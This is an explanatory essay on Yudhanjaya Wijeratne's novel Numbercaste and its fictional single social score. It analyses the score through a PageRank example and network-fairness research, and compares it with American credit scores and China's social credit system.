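# Yudhanjaya Wijeratne's Numbercaste and the fiction of algorithmic social scoring

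## The author, the story and NumberCorp's rise to power

Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, a Sri Lankan writer and data researcher, self-published his first novel, *Numbercaste*, in 2017. This science fiction story takes place mostly in the 2030s and follows NumberCorp, a Silicon Valley company that collects whatever it can learn about a person and reduces it to a single score, the Number. Banks and employers start to rely on the Number, and in time it determines where people can live and whether a nightclub will let them in. SF Encyclopedia's *Wijeratne, Yudhanjaya* describes the company's goal as something like utopia, achieved through centralised AI profiling of every human being. In *Showing the world we too can write science fiction*, an interview with the Colombo newspaper The Sunday Times, Wijeratne describes it less favourably, as "an algorithmically enforced caste system of sorts".

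Sri Lankan readers already knew Wijeratne, who is largely self-taught, for his political blog, Icaruswept. He had also worked as a technology journalist at the news site Readme. He wrote the novel while working in marketing at WSO2, a Colombo software firm, and by the time it came out he was a researcher at LIRNEasia, a technology policy think tank, where he used very large data sets to study human behaviour. He explained his turn to fiction in Lanka Comic Con's *The Sri Lankan Sci-fi Novel “Numbercaste” just dropped, and it’s hot* (2017), saying that all his political writing had done was turn him "into a giant ass", and that making things was harder than criticising them but a lot more fun.

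### Two failed versions

Wijeratne (2017), in *Introspecting on Numbercaste*, traces the book to 2015, when he read Dave Eggers's *The Circle*, a novel about a young woman who goes to work for an all-seeing internet company, and decided he had a lot to add. In a later interview, Platform's *Yudhanjaya Wijeratne*, he starts instead with the American credit score, which flabbergasted him as a South Asian who had never had to deal with credit. By the middle of 2015 he wanted to reimagine it with social capital, the worth of a person's connections, in place of debt. The two accounts can both be true, since credit scores gave him the idea and reading Eggers seems to have given him the confidence to pursue it.

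Wijeratne began with what he knew, writing about a journalist who drives up to interview Julius Common, the reclusive head of an all-powerful company then named Society. The journalist plans a warts-and-all portrait like the one Walter Isaacson wrote of Steve Jobs. After twenty pages Wijeratne had nothing left to say. He was used to writing pieces of two or three thousand words, and he compared those to sprints and a novel to a marathon.

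The next attempt had four main characters: a software engineer who had lost their legs in an accident, the journalist again, an executive or PR person close to Common who could reveal the company's lies, and a homeless man who lived off the grid and remembered how things used to be. Wijeratne composed bits of it in his head while walking up and down an abandoned highway project in Ragama. He says it failed miserably because he could barely handle one main character.

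His job at WSO2 rescued the book. He had been dazzled by the firm's events as a journalist, and once he worked there he saw the effort that went into dazzling people and the clashes among those who did it. So he took the journalist from the earlier drafts and made him an employee who watches the novel's company grow from inside. This version kept progressing. He wrote it after hours, at his desk while the traffic cleared and sometimes, according to his web page *Numbercaste*, in Maradana railway station. He had a first draft of more than 75,000 words in November 2016. The novelist Nayomi Munaweera and a colleague, the machine learning specialist CD Athuraliya, both told him to keep polishing before he published, and he wrote five drafts in all, according to the note that Wijeratne (2017) first posted. Athuraliya and another friend, the lecturer Nisansa de Silva, also filled him in on political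 and technological trends he knew less about.

Patrick Udo, who narrates the finished story, more or less combines the journalist and the PR person from the four-character draft. The change had a drawback, though, because the engineer and the homeless man, who were best placed to see a ranking of human worth from below, are no longer leads.

### Patrick Udo and Julius Common

Udo is a communications man and the son of a famous old-school journalist, according to a reader's review of *Numbercaste* on Goodreads. In the Indian edition's blurb, which the bookshop Champaca reproduces, NumberCorp offers him a marketing job. He leaves to take it because jobs are rare in the 2030s. In California he works beside Wurth, the company's talented marketer. He also gets to know Liu Heng, the very tall, reserved engineer who built half of NumberCorp and whose old university treats him like a rock star.

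Common stands above them all. He was born in 2000 and grew up with the internet, and Thamara Kandabada, another Goodreads reviewer, describes him as scarred, eccentric and prone to bending other people's sense of reality. The book blogger Mike Finn found him the scariest thing in the novel because he is sincere. Common wants enough power to change how the world assigns value, and has little interest in money or status. He is capable of compassion but lets nobody stand in his way. Wijeratne had living people in mind, or at least saw the resemblance. He told Lanka Comic Con that Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos were "the proto-Julius Commons", with the infrastructure already in place.

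Much of the book concerns the relationship between these two men. Blood and Porridge's *From sci-fi to Sri-fi*, a review by a blogger who had lived in Sri Lanka for about six years, compares it to James Boswell's with Samuel Johnson and traces Udo's path from humble employee to trusted lieutenant to outcast. In The Sunday Times' *Efflorescence of South Asian Sci-Fi*, Rohan Samarajiva (a mentor of Wijeratne's, so not a neutral party) calls the main characters conflicted people "settling accounts with father figures". That helps explain why Udo, a journalist's son, leaves his father's trade for a company with no respect for it and attaches himself to a man with a mission.

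The ending has an odd structure. A biography of Common follows the main story, and then an epilogue resumes the story. One Goodreads reader assumed the novel was over when the biography began, and thought the epilogue should have been the real last chapter. Another reader, Shashi, noted that the book finishes where it started and still wanted to know more about what had happened to Common. No revolution takes place, and Nadishka Aloysius points out that most people in the novel accept the "new normal". She also notes that Udo is living very comfortably at the end, so falling out with Common has evidently not ruined him.

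### How NumberCorp gets its power

In a speech from the novel, collected in Goodreads' *Numbercaste Quotes*, a character argues that history is mostly a history of systems, such as agriculture, Christianity, guns and file-sharing networks. The speaker says that people don't notice a new system until they can't avoid it, and that it lasts only if there is "enough incentive, on a human level" to keep it running. NumberCorp's rise illustrates this theory, since at nearly every step somebody outside the company gets something they want and the company gets something bigger.

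The novel's account begins with a volunteer group called Bitnation, which set up the Blockchain Emergency ID (BE-ID) in 2015 for refugees without documents. The scheme gave each person a unique ID using public-key cryptography, in which people prove who they are with a secret key that others can check against a public one. Relatives could confirm that a person belonged to their family. Bitnation then published the IDs on the Bitcoin blockchain, a ledger copied across Bitcoin users' computers worldwide, so that no government could erase them. BE-ID was later aligned with UN guidelines and then linked to a VISA card, which gave refugees access to aid and financial services. People who had fled the Syrian war without papers therefore had good reason to sign up.

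Common, who turned fifteen that year, was still a teenager when he conceived his own version, a global identity. It became his first hit. He sold it to the UN, then to almost every government in the world, and by the time the Number appears it has replaced passports and visas. Governments get a secure, fast ID that works across borders. Common gets the groundwork for everything later, because anyone who wants to score the whole population must first know which bank account, police record and Facebook profile belong to the same person. The narrator admires BE-ID because no country, government or company could take away a person's identity, yet Common, who profits from it, goes on to build a company that can take away nearly everything else.

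Banks and employers come next. As Kartik, a Goodreads reviewer, describes the pitch, the Number is supposed to measure a person's influence and value, which makes credit scoring easier for banks and hiring easier for firms. Both can use it to save work, whether or not they believe in Common's utopia. But once lenders and employers look at the Number, anyone who needs a loan or a salary has to take it seriously, and the company no longer has to persuade individuals. A character in one passage on Goodreads boasts of having "every piece of data on 200 million people", from their bank accounts to whom they influence and how much.

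Some of that data belongs to other companies, and at some point Facebook cuts NumberCorp off. NumberCorp plans to respond by lowering the Numbers of Facebook's users and telling them that Facebook is to blame. It will say that it needs the data and that users have a right to share it, then keep lowering their scores "until they riot on the Internet" and Facebook comes begging. This is very good leverage, because users who fear for their own prospects do the lobbying while the company hurting them poses as their champion. The plan also contradicts the idea that the Number reflects a person's worth, since the people whose scores fall have done nothing to cause it.

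NumberCorp chooses Sri Lanka as its test site, a country that has lost ten million people to a superbug in the novel's near future. A character quoted in Blood and Porridge says the company needs "a sort of guinea pig", meaning a small population that it can monitor while it repeatedly tests its algorithms. Sri Lanka is suitable because nearly everyone is online and because "the government will let us do whatever the hell we want" so long as its ministers are happy. Unlike the earlier groups in this sequence, ordinary Sri Lankans don't seem to have been offered anything.

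The case for bringing the Number into public life sounds much better elsewhere in the novel. Common gives the example of a police officer with corruption or brutality on record. The officer's Number would fall below the level the job requires, and someone with a cleaner record would take over. This would appeal to anyone who has paid a bribe at a roadside checkpoint, and Wijeratne meant it as a serious argument. He told The Sunday Times that the Number has made the novel's world fairer, with politicians held to account and corruption "almost dead". He also gave China a scoring system of its own in the book. But a rule like the one for police officers would give NumberCorp a say in who may work for the state, though no one voted for that. The company also promises to end corruption, yet it chose Sri Lanka for its trials partly because the politicians there were so easy to please.

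Finn lists trolling, bribery, blackmail and physical attacks among the methods used to silence or discredit people who oppose NumberCorp or warn others about it. Zhanna Poyarkova, who reviewed the book in Russian on Goodreads, goes further, saying that the system's owners kill critics or use deepfakes to make them look like fools. Deepfakes suit a firm that deals in reputations, since a critic who looks foolish presumably loses points as well as the argument. Apart from bribery, the theory about incentives doesn't explain these methods. Finn argues that the company was gathering power, rather than selling technology or information, by forcing everyone to accept its estimate of a person's worth. It can't keep that power if many people say openly that the estimate is wrong.

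### The man who needed the job

Udo narrates all of this years later. Finn describes the book as an insider's unauthorised account which at first reads like any start-up memoir, except for an air of foreboding, and which turns out to be "as much confession and apology" as a record of success. The tone stays calm while the events get worse. Kandabada points out that Udo is writing for people in his own future who already live with the Number, so he has to explain himself to them, but not their world.

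The older Udo looks back with discomfort on what his younger self was certain of. On the press, his father's profession, the younger man says, "We were the Good Guys. Changing the World. Doing the Important Stuff." The older man remembers evenings on the roof with Wurth, when they smoked and sneered at the rich while dreaming of owning the same streets, and thinks "what strange and thoughtless creatures we were". Common liked to say that the company stood on the shoulders of giants, and Udo writes that it never occurred to him then that "we were the shadow that they projected". One Goodreads reviewer noticed that when Udo does wrong, he is always sure that it is right for humanity and the company, and only questions it afterwards. Finn blames the pace at which Common moves his people from one victory to the next, which leaves nobody time to ask whether they should do something just because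 they can.

Udo's narration makes it easy to imagine joining NumberCorp. That is more uncomfortable than a victim's account, which would have made the company easy to hate, and it is probably truer to how such firms recruit. Udo writes that it is remarkable "what you can get used to doing for a living" when you know that you would otherwise starve. This is a fair excuse for a young man who takes the only good offer in a decade without jobs, and everyone under the Number could give the same excuse for going along with it.

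Hunger explains why Udo took the job, but not the luxuries that came with his score. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Blood and Porridge quotes, he describes checking his score every morning and what it brought him: the best tables in restaurants, the VIP section of any club, first-class seats on aeroplanes. His regret, however sincere, hasn't made him give up these comforts. The novel doesn't address whether that makes his apology hollow. Wijeratne told the critic Gautham Shenoy in 2018 that he had put a disclaimer at the back of the book saying he had not written it as a moral tale.

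## How the Number is calculated and how it sorts people

In August 2017 Wijeratne told The Sunday Times that the Number is "PageRank for people", a way to distil someone's social influence into one metric. PageRank is Google's original method of ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more when it comes from a highly ranked page. The novel apparently gives no formula, so this comparison is the best available clue to how the Number works. Reviewers list what goes into the score and what people get for it, but not how NumberCorp weights each input, and one Goodreads reader says there is "barely a mention of the underlying technology".

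### What the company counts

NumberCorp's data includes a person's salary, bank balance, credit card rating, police record and social media profile, according to Blood and Porridge. On Goodreads, Zhanna Poyarkova adds purchases and travel, and Bradley adds whether you give up your seat to an old person. When Wijeratne wondered where the data would come from, he started with Facebook. He called social media the inverse of *1984* because people volunteer where they are, who they are with and how they feel, so no state has to spy on them.

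The score then affects nearly everything. The publisher's description mentions education as well as housing and nightclubs. Poyarkova writes that people with low ratings can't find work or get into a decent restaurant, while Udo, near the top, flies first class. Common also wants an AI assistant that will tell people how to raise their scores. Nadishka Aloysius, another reader, says that the Number would advise you on whom to interact with, which would make sense if it ranks people the way PageRank ranks web pages.

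### How PageRank works

The simplest way to measure influence is to count how many people endorse someone. PageRank also asks who the endorsers are, which depends on who endorses them, and so on. Rieder (2012), in *What is in PageRank?*, calls it a "recursive status index" for this reason. For person i, the formula is:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

N is the number of people, and the sum runs over everyone j who endorses i. L(j) is the number of people j endorses, so someone who endorses ten people gives each of them a tenth of what they would give if they endorsed only one. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, sets how much endorsements matter. Everyone gets an equal share of the remaining 15%.

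*FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) describes the same thing as a random walk. A walker moves from each person to someone that person endorses, but occasionally jumps to anybody at all. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends with them.

In a small example that isn't from the novel, A and B endorse each other, C endorses A, and D endorses B. Nobody endorses C or D, so they get only the equal slice, 0.15/4 = 0.0375. A and B get 0.4625 each, more than twelve times as much. The other rows of the table each change one person's endorsements.

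| Who endorses whom | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting position | 0.4625 | 0.4625 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| A endorses C as well as B | 0.4625 | 0.266 | 0.234 | 0.0375 |
| D endorses C instead of B | 0.4625 | 0.431 | 0.069 | 0.0375 |
| A endorses C instead of B | 0.4625 | 0.069 | 0.431 | 0.0375 |

C endorses only A throughout. C's score rises sixfold when A endorses C but less than doubles when D does, even though A splits its endorsement in two and D gives C its whole endorsement. At these scores, C would need endorsements from more than six others like D to match half of A's.

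The scores add up to 1, so when C gains, someone else loses. When A endorses C as well as B, B drops from 0.4625 to 0.266 despite having done nothing wrong. A loses nothing, because B and C both endorse A and pass back whatever A gives them. If B understood the formula, B would have a good reason to keep A from endorsing anyone else.

### The artist, the billionaire and the politician

Common argues that the Number is fairer than money. Wijeratne made the case quite warmly to The Sunday Times, saying that in the novel's world an artist can be as important as a billionaire, and a civil servant as popular as an Instagram celebrity. Today, he said, someone with a Rothschild's fortune, or a particularly corrupt Sri Lankan politician, is set up for a long time. In a Goodreads review, Thamara Kandabada adds that race, religion and wealth don't matter under the Number, so a gay Black artist could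 have as much influence as a white American on Wall Street.

The example partly supports this. If C is the artist and B the billionaire, one endorsement from A brings them almost level, even though C hasn't earned any money. A society that worked like this would be open to some people who are shut out for lack of money. But A, who was already at the top, decides whom to endorse.

Wijeratne also said that the scientist "who toils in silence" becomes as well known as the socialite. It is hard to see how PageRank could do this, because a scientist whom nobody endorses is in C's original position, with the lowest score the formula allows, however good the science. NumberCorp would have to judge the work itself, and it would then be measuring something other than influence.

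Suppose next that B is a corrupt politician and D is a fed-up voter. D's defection to C lowers B's score by about 7%, while A's defection would lower it by 85%. A real politician has many voters, and their small endorsements add up, so a politician whom the whole country had come to despise could still end up with a low Number. But the Number would weight each citizen's disapproval by rank, which elections are designed to avoid. A politician who kept the support of high-scoring people could therefore withstand the anger of many people with low scores.

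The inputs include salary and bank balance. These may count for very little, though it would be odd for a company to collect them if they didn't matter. Money can also buy the sort of life in which one meets people like A.

### When people prefer their own kind

Kandabada's claim looks safer on race, which isn't among the inputs that reviewers report. But people tend to connect with others like themselves, a habit that sociologists call homophily, so a score that depends on connections can reflect race even if nobody enters it into a database.

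*Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs* (Borgs, Henning and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens in a mathematical model of a growing network. Newcomers arrive one at a time and form ties, mostly with members who already have many, and they may prefer their own group or the other. The ties are mutual, like Facebook friendships. Members differ only in their group and their ties, so nobody is more talented or better behaved than anyone else. When the damping factor is small, a group's total PageRank depends mainly on its size and on the average share of people's ties that go to its members. From this the researchers conjecture that a minority's share of PageRank is smaller than its share of the population if people clearly prefer their own group, and larger if they prefer the other. They illustrated the theory with simulated networks of 100,000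 members, one in six of them from the minority.

The conjecture covers only small damping factors, and 0.85 is not small. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone in the network to be hostile to the minority. *Minorities in networks and algorithms*, a 2022 review of related models, similarly describes an inequality in visibility that "emerges irrespective of individuals' abilities". It measures visibility by a group's average number of ties.

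Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau (2024) found in *Fairness Rising from the Ranks* that PageRank mirrors the distribution of ties at most positions in a ranking but can equalise the representation of minorities at the very top, whereas HITS, another method of ranking by links, amplifies the existing bias. This doesn't contradict Borgs and colleagues, because a minority could have its fair share of the top places and still have less than its fair share of the total score. It suggests that HITS would have been a worse model for NumberCorp than PageRank. For most people in the novel, though, the top places matter less than whether they clear the threshold for a job.

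An even simpler score, the number of ties a person has, can skew a ranking much more. Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025), in *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, proved that if both groups prefer ties within their own group and the majority ends up with a large enough lead in ties, the minority disappears from the top of the ranking. With a minority of 20%, practically everyone in the top 80% would belong to the majority. That is close to a literal caste system, but the condition is hard to meet. The necessary lead grows roughly with the square root of the network's size. Among a million people it would be thousands of ties, which is more than the number of friends most people have, so a milder advantage for the majority seems much more likely than a complete separation of the groups.

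Whether a low-scoring group could help itself by sticking together depends on its size. The 2022 review found that homophily at first hurts minorities by cutting them off from the larger group, but that they recover as it increases. *Stronger together?* (2024) describes a "homophily trap" for groups that make up less than 25% of a network, where more ties within the group reduce its visibility and opportunities. Under the Number, then, members of a small minority might have to choose between raising their scores and associating with each other.

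NumberCorp could correct the tilt. Kariotakis and Konar start with an ordinary PageRank calculation and, after every round, move the scores to the nearest set that gives each group a chosen share of the total. In one test on a network of political books, PageRank gave the red group 47%, and the target was 90%. A cruder method, which adjusts only the finished scores, met the target by reducing 37 of the 49 blue books to zero. The new method met it without reducing any to zero. They also offer a version with a guaranteed minimum score, inspired by John Rawls's theory of justice. Across 22 real data sets, the correction added at most 10% to the computing time, so Common would have little basis for objecting that fairness takes too much computation.

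But the mathematics doesn't determine what share each group should have. Kariotakis and Konar leave the target to the user, and so does *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025), which changes the weights of links instead. In the novel, NumberCorp would choose the target. A third approach, in *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (2026), raises a disadvantaged group's score by changing who links to whom, and can handle a network of millions in a few minutes. This is harmless enough for web pages, but applied to people it would mean rearranging their friendships. An AI assistant that recommends whom to talk to would be a convenient way to do it.

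Whether a ranking needs correcting depends on what one thinks it is for. Shen and colleagues borrow two positions from earlier work on fairness. Under the first, "what you see is what you get", the scores reflect people's true importance, so a lopsided ranking can be fair. Under the second, "we're all equal", each group should appear near the top in proportion to its size, and a ranking needs correcting if it doesn't achieve this. Common seems to want both. He sells the Number to banks and employers as an accurate measure of a person, and to everyone else as the end of discrimination. If people mostly befriend people like themselves, he may have to give up one of these claims.

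### Influence and good conduct

The novel also combines influence and goodness, which PageRank keeps separate. Wijeratne defines the Number as a measure of influence, but his characters and readers often treat it as a measure of goodness. One Goodreads reviewer quotes a line from the book that describes it as "the measure of your value as a human being", and Aloysius says it depends on how good a human being someone is. Kandabada describes people being rewarded both for good deeds and for making the right connections, as if these went together.

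A person's score often doesn't match their character. Plenty of influential people behave badly, and someone who spends years caring for a sick parent may lose touch with everybody who could raise their score. In the four-person example, the numbers would be the same whether C was a good person or a crook.

Common's favourite example is the brutal police officer who falls below the score the job requires. A police force can remove that officer without knowing who his friends are, if it has an honest record of complaints and the will to act on it. Counting influence could even protect him. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that the Number were the average of two marks out of 100, one for conduct and one for influence, and that the police required 52. A brutal officer with 20 for conduct and 90 for influence would score 55 and keep his job, while a decent officer with 90 for conduct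 and 10 for influence would score 50 and lose hers.

NumberCorp could avoid this particular result by giving conduct more weight, but any single score lets people offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another. Separate scores would be fairer and much more useful to an employer, but less useful to Common, whose power comes from having one figure that everybody needs.

The mixture also makes the Number harder to argue with. If it measured only influence, a low score would be unfortunate but not shameful. Once people believe it also measures goodness, a restaurant that turns someone away seems to be judging them morally, and they may half believe the judgement.

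### Why Wijeratne calls it a caste system

The title comes from this sorting. In The Sunday Times, Wijeratne called the Number an algorithmically enforced caste system, then asked whether society today isn't the same thing, with humans still doing the work that computers will take over.

Unlike a caste, a Number can change. People are born into a caste and normally stay in it whatever they do, but someone in the novel can climb by behaving well or meeting the right people. Anyone at the bottom of a hereditary order would probably prefer the Number. But the climb depends on people higher up, who may lose by it, as B did when A took up C. The children of people with high Numbers presumably grow up among their parents' friends and start with better connections. A score could pass from one generation to the next this way, even without a rule requiring it.

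The owner of a movable score can also threaten to lower it, a kind of control that birth-based caste doesn't offer because ancestry can't be changed. Blood and Porridge says the book's central question is whether the Number will lock people into separate tiers and keep them obedient with the threat of demotion. Both could happen at once, since people who can't easily rise may still be terrified of falling. NumberCorp's plan to lower the scores of Facebook's users depends on that fear.

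Rohan Samarajiva interprets caste more broadly. In his Sunday Times review, he argues that the novel's real subject is how societies have always sorted people into groups and treated some better than others, though it could also be read as a long reflection on China's social credit system. He thinks a South Asian author has an advantage in writing about caste, by which he means not only the original form based on birth but also modern mutations, such as distinctions based on the college someone attended, or between doctors and nurses, or engineers and technical officers.

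Samarajiva's reading suits the book better than a narrow one about surveillance technology. The distinction between doctor and nurse involves no computer, but it still affects how strangers speak to a person. It also has some basis in training, which makes such classifications hard to object to. They start from a difference that matters for one purpose, and people then apply them in situations where it doesn't. A bank may reasonably care whether a customer repays loans, but under the Number a nightclub, which has no such reason, looks at the same figure.

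Wijeratne doubts that anyone can escape this. In *Love the journey. Live for it*, an interview with Shenoy (2018), he called the Number the logical end of a process that began with supermarket and airline loyalty schemes. A rich man who spends 20,000 rupees a month at the supermarket gets a discount, while the poor man behind him in the queue pays full price. Wijeratne thinks advantage has led to more advantage since people first stored grain. He may be right about the tendency, but a supermarket discount doesn't decide whether the poor man can get a job. Societies can change, and have changed, how much one classification affects the rest of a person's life, even if they never stop classifying people.

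### Whose utopia?

Shenoy suggested that the novel's world is both utopian and dystopian, depending on whether one cares more about equality and transparency or about privacy and freedom of choice. Wijeratne answered by describing an exhibit for which he had downloaded and sorted about seven thousand tweets containing the word "utopia". He found Islamic, militant Buddhist, socialist and libertarian utopias, among others, and concluded that each one is a dystopia for people who don't believe in it. He thinks society moves along clumsily while these visions compete.

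This is a good account of why readers disagree about the Number, but Shenoy's choice makes the bargain look better than it is. People in the novel give up their privacy, but it is doubtful that they get equality in return if the Number works at all like PageRank and they choose their friends as people usually do.

Wijeratne's picture of competing utopias also suggests an objection to the Number that he doesn't make himself. Someone who counts for little at work may be respected at the temple or in the family. These separate rankings are often unjust, but they give people more than one way to earn respect. As Kandabada points out on Goodreads, the Number replaces many dysfunctional hierarchies with a single one. A believer in some other utopia would then have to live by Common's scale in every part of life.

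He told Shenoy that he expects people to cope by wearing a mask, a public persona for states and companies to analyse, and taking it off in the evenings, at home and among friends. That might work against a system that only watches public behaviour, but it would be much harder under the Number, which also counts who their friends are.

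## Comparison with credit bureaus, China's social credit system and European law

Wijeratne traces the Number back through the American credit score to the supermarket loyalty card. He told Shenoy that these schemes grew more complex until the world ended up with "that great plague – the FICO score", and that all of them reward people who spend more. Most US lenders use a formula from the American company FICO to predict whether a borrower will repay. The formula uses files that credit bureaus such as Experian compile on people's loans and credit cards.

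FICO publishes approximate weights for its score. Payment history makes up 35%, the amounts a person owes 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. Salary, savings and friends don't count. The claim about spending is wrong as it stands. A supermarket gives points for a big bill, but a big card bill can lower a FICO score, because the score depends partly on how much of their available credit people are using.

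Wijeratne has a better case than the weights suggest, though. Suppose a poor borrower owes $600 on a card with a $1,000 limit, and a rich one owes $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. The poor borrower is using 60% of the available credit and the rich one 30%, so the rich one looks safer despite owing five times as much. People without savings are also more likely to miss a payment, and someone who has never borrowed has no FICO score, however careful they are with money. He complained to Platform that the system locks people "into credit cards and debt and spending", which is a fair criticism even though the score doesn't measure spending.

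He is also right that such scores spread beyond their original use. American landlords often check credit scores, car insurers in most states use scores built from the same credit files, and employers can see an applicant's credit report, though not the score, with the applicant's permission.

### The Experian case study

Wijeratne had seen this industry more closely than most novelists. In *WSO2Con Insights*, Wijeratne (2015), then at WSO2, wrote up a talk by Rafael Garcia-Navarro, Experian's head of analytics. Garcia-Navarro explained that in credit intelligence "everything is linked", from where people vote to their loans and smartphone plans. Experian wanted to respond to new data in under 200 milliseconds, faster than a person can react. Its system picked out relevant events from a customer's online activity, recalculated a score and sent a decision back to the marketing platforms. One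 component had only 50 milliseconds to do its part, and the engineers later cut its time to between three and five.

Much of NumberCorp already exists. Experian had linked data and a score that kept changing, and it could advise customers on what to buy and which cards to keep, like the AI assistant that Common wants. But this fast-changing score helped to decide what to promote to somebody, so if it was wrong, they saw an advertisement for something they didn't want. Wijeratne invented a marketing score that has the consequences of a credit score and more.

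Wijeratne told Alphonsus, in *Bringing a familiar flavour to sci-fi*, that his work on this kind of case study inspired the novel, and that market forces were creating "a system far more terrifying than any dictator in Sri Lanka" could have dreamed of. But he says he knew what he wanted to write by mid-2015, and the Experian piece dates from October of that year, so Experian probably influenced how the book developed more than it prompted the idea.

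### What he expected China to do

When the novel came out, Wijeratne talked more about China. He told The Sunday Times that he had learned of the Chinese plan in 2016 from an article in the Independent and was "both elated and terrified", elated because he had evidently got the concept right. He then read Chinese newspaper coverage of it and wrote China into the story. He expected the real system by 2020. On Goodreads he identified the system as Sesame Credit, which is a private company's score. In 2018 he told Shenoy that "The Numbercaste has happened", pointing out that people in China often list their credit scores on dating sites.

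In a later interview with Platform, Wijeratne complicates the 2017 version of the story by saying he was already following what China was doing with credit algorithms in early 2015, before he had settled on the book. The 2017 version is closer to the events, and his note on the novel's origins, written that June, doesn't mention China. He may well have had the idea independently, but he wasn't the first to have it, since Chinese officials were already giving citizens points in 2010.

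Wijeratne's web page *Numbercaste* now lists the "epic and convoluted history" of China's social credit system among the book's seeds, along with pilot projects in Wenzhou and Chengdu and "all the increasingly unhinged Western reporting". He had first learned of the system from a British newspaper and expected it in full within four years. Greenfield, in *Sincerity Systems*, likewise finds more hyperbole than solid technical reporting in the Western press, and *The Global Age of Algorithm* names The Economist as the worst offender.

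### What China built

The early experiment that Wijeratne described to The Sunday Times took place in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province. In 2010 its government gave each adult 1,000 points, then added or deducted points for conduct. It graded people from A to D and gave high scorers perks. Wijeratne called the project a failure and noted that even state-owned newspapers criticised it. The Beijing Times compared the grades to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued in occupied China during the war.

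In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020, which is where Wijeratne got his date. It wanted officials to record whether government bodies, businesses, courts and individuals met their obligations, share those records, and reward or punish them based on the results. The plan didn't call for giving each citizen one overall score.

In 2015 China's central bank authorised eight companies to develop consumer credit systems because much of the population had no credit history, as RADII's *Into the Black Mirror* recounts. One was an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba; the affiliate is now called Ant Group. Its Sesame Credit score ran from 350 to 950 and took account of a person's connections as well as their payments, so it came closer to the Number than any FICO score does. But joining was voluntary, and the usual reward was a perk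 such as renting a bicycle without a deposit. *Social credit fears will taint China's Sesame Credit* (2019) distinguishes it from the state's systems, which had different aims and used different data, and judges that its growth had probably plateaued by then.

Sesame also fits Wijeratne's remark about spending better than FICO does. A researcher told China Digital Times that Chinese articles and forum threads advised people to raise their scores by shopping more with Alipay, Ant's payment service, and suspected that the real purpose was to encourage consumption in a country of savers. A shopping company has an obvious interest in a score that rises when people shop, though tips from users don't prove how a secret formula works.

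The state scheme most like the Number was in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province. Residents started with 1,000 points, lost some for traffic offences, gained some for volunteering or donating, and received grades from AAA to D. The scheme scored only conduct, whereas the Number also scores influence. In 2019 the national planning agency said cities could use such scores to reward people but not to punish them.

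The courts' blacklist has had much harsher effects. Since 2013 Chinese courts have listed people who fail to obey a judgment, typically by not paying a debt. Fortune (2019) described a man named Kong who could no longer borrow money or fly, and who had to take the cheapest seat on trains. By the end of 2018 the courts had blocked people from taking more than 17 million flights and 5 million high-speed train trips. These figures count journeys, so the number of people was smaller. The punishment is easier to understand than a Number, because a court has ruled against the person, who knows what the debt is. According to Beijing Review, a state magazine, the restrictions exist to make debtors pay.

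None of this needed much artificial intelligence. DigiChina's *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* found that officials based decisions on what people had already done and did not use the predictive algorithms described in foreign reports.

### After the deadline

China still had no national score at the end of 2020. That December, the State Council told officials to stop inventing punishments that had no basis in law, and much of the work since then has been an attempt to put the system in order.

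In March 2025 the General Offices of the ruling Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 measures in *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025). According to the State Council, they aim to build a unified national market. The measures begin with the government itself. Public bodies that break promises, such as those in contracts and investment deals, have the breach recorded and lose access to some state funds and awards. In the novel, Common also promises to hold the powerful to account, though in China the state is keeping records on itself. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) concluded that the new rules still don't amount to a universal score for every person and company.

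In April 2026, the planning agency and other departments issued more lists, setting out 13 categories of information that belong in public credit records and 14 kinds of punishment, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). In July, Zhao's *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成* (2026) reported new rules on listing seriously untrustworthy parties in finance. Local governments are still legislating too. In Liaoning province, the Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026) defines social credit, without reference to popularity, as whether people and organisations act in good faith and meet their legal and contractual duties. It also has a chapter on protecting the rights of those on record.

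A national law would settle much of this. The planning agency published a draft in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Computed scores may develop faster for companies than for people. Backer (2026) expects data analysis, and in some cases automated decisions, to drive the corporate side of the system.

### The Number beside the real systems

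| | The Number | American credit scores | China's social credit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | One private company | Private bureaus and formula makers | Courts, ministries and local governments |
| What data | Money, police records, purchases, conduct and connections | Borrowing and repayment | Mainly legal and contractual duties |
| One score or many lists | One score | Several scores for similar purposes | Many lists, plus some local scores |
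| What follows from it | Work, housing, travel and nightlife | Loans, and often rent and insurance | Set restrictions that differ by list |
| Appeal or exit | NumberCorp lowers scores when it suits the company | A legal right to dispute errors; people can avoid borrowing, at a cost | Official routes to correction and repair; no opting out of a court list |

The Chinese arrangement is confusing even in China. In Caixin's *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026), Liu Xinhai criticised a video in which the well-known professor Li Daokui discussed public records, bank credit, court defaulters and ratings on internet platforms together. Viewers might think that they could fix problems with any of these on Credit China, a government website. Liu warned that people who can't tell the systems apart may go to the wrong office or fall prey to firms that sell "credit repair". People under the Number would not have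 this problem, because there is only one score and one company to complain to.

When the systems are separate, a man on the court's list can still have a good reputation on a shopping platform, and he knows he can get off the list by paying the debt. Under the Number, one setback affects everything, whether or not it was his fault. No reviewer of the novel mentions a way to appeal a score.

Credit repair in China is also limited. According to Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), it changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired" but never deletes the record. In the United States, most negative entries disappear from a credit report after seven years. The novel seems bleakest about leaving the system altogether, since the narrator, in a passage that readers posted on Goodreads, calls the Number "a massive alternate reality that no-one can escape from".

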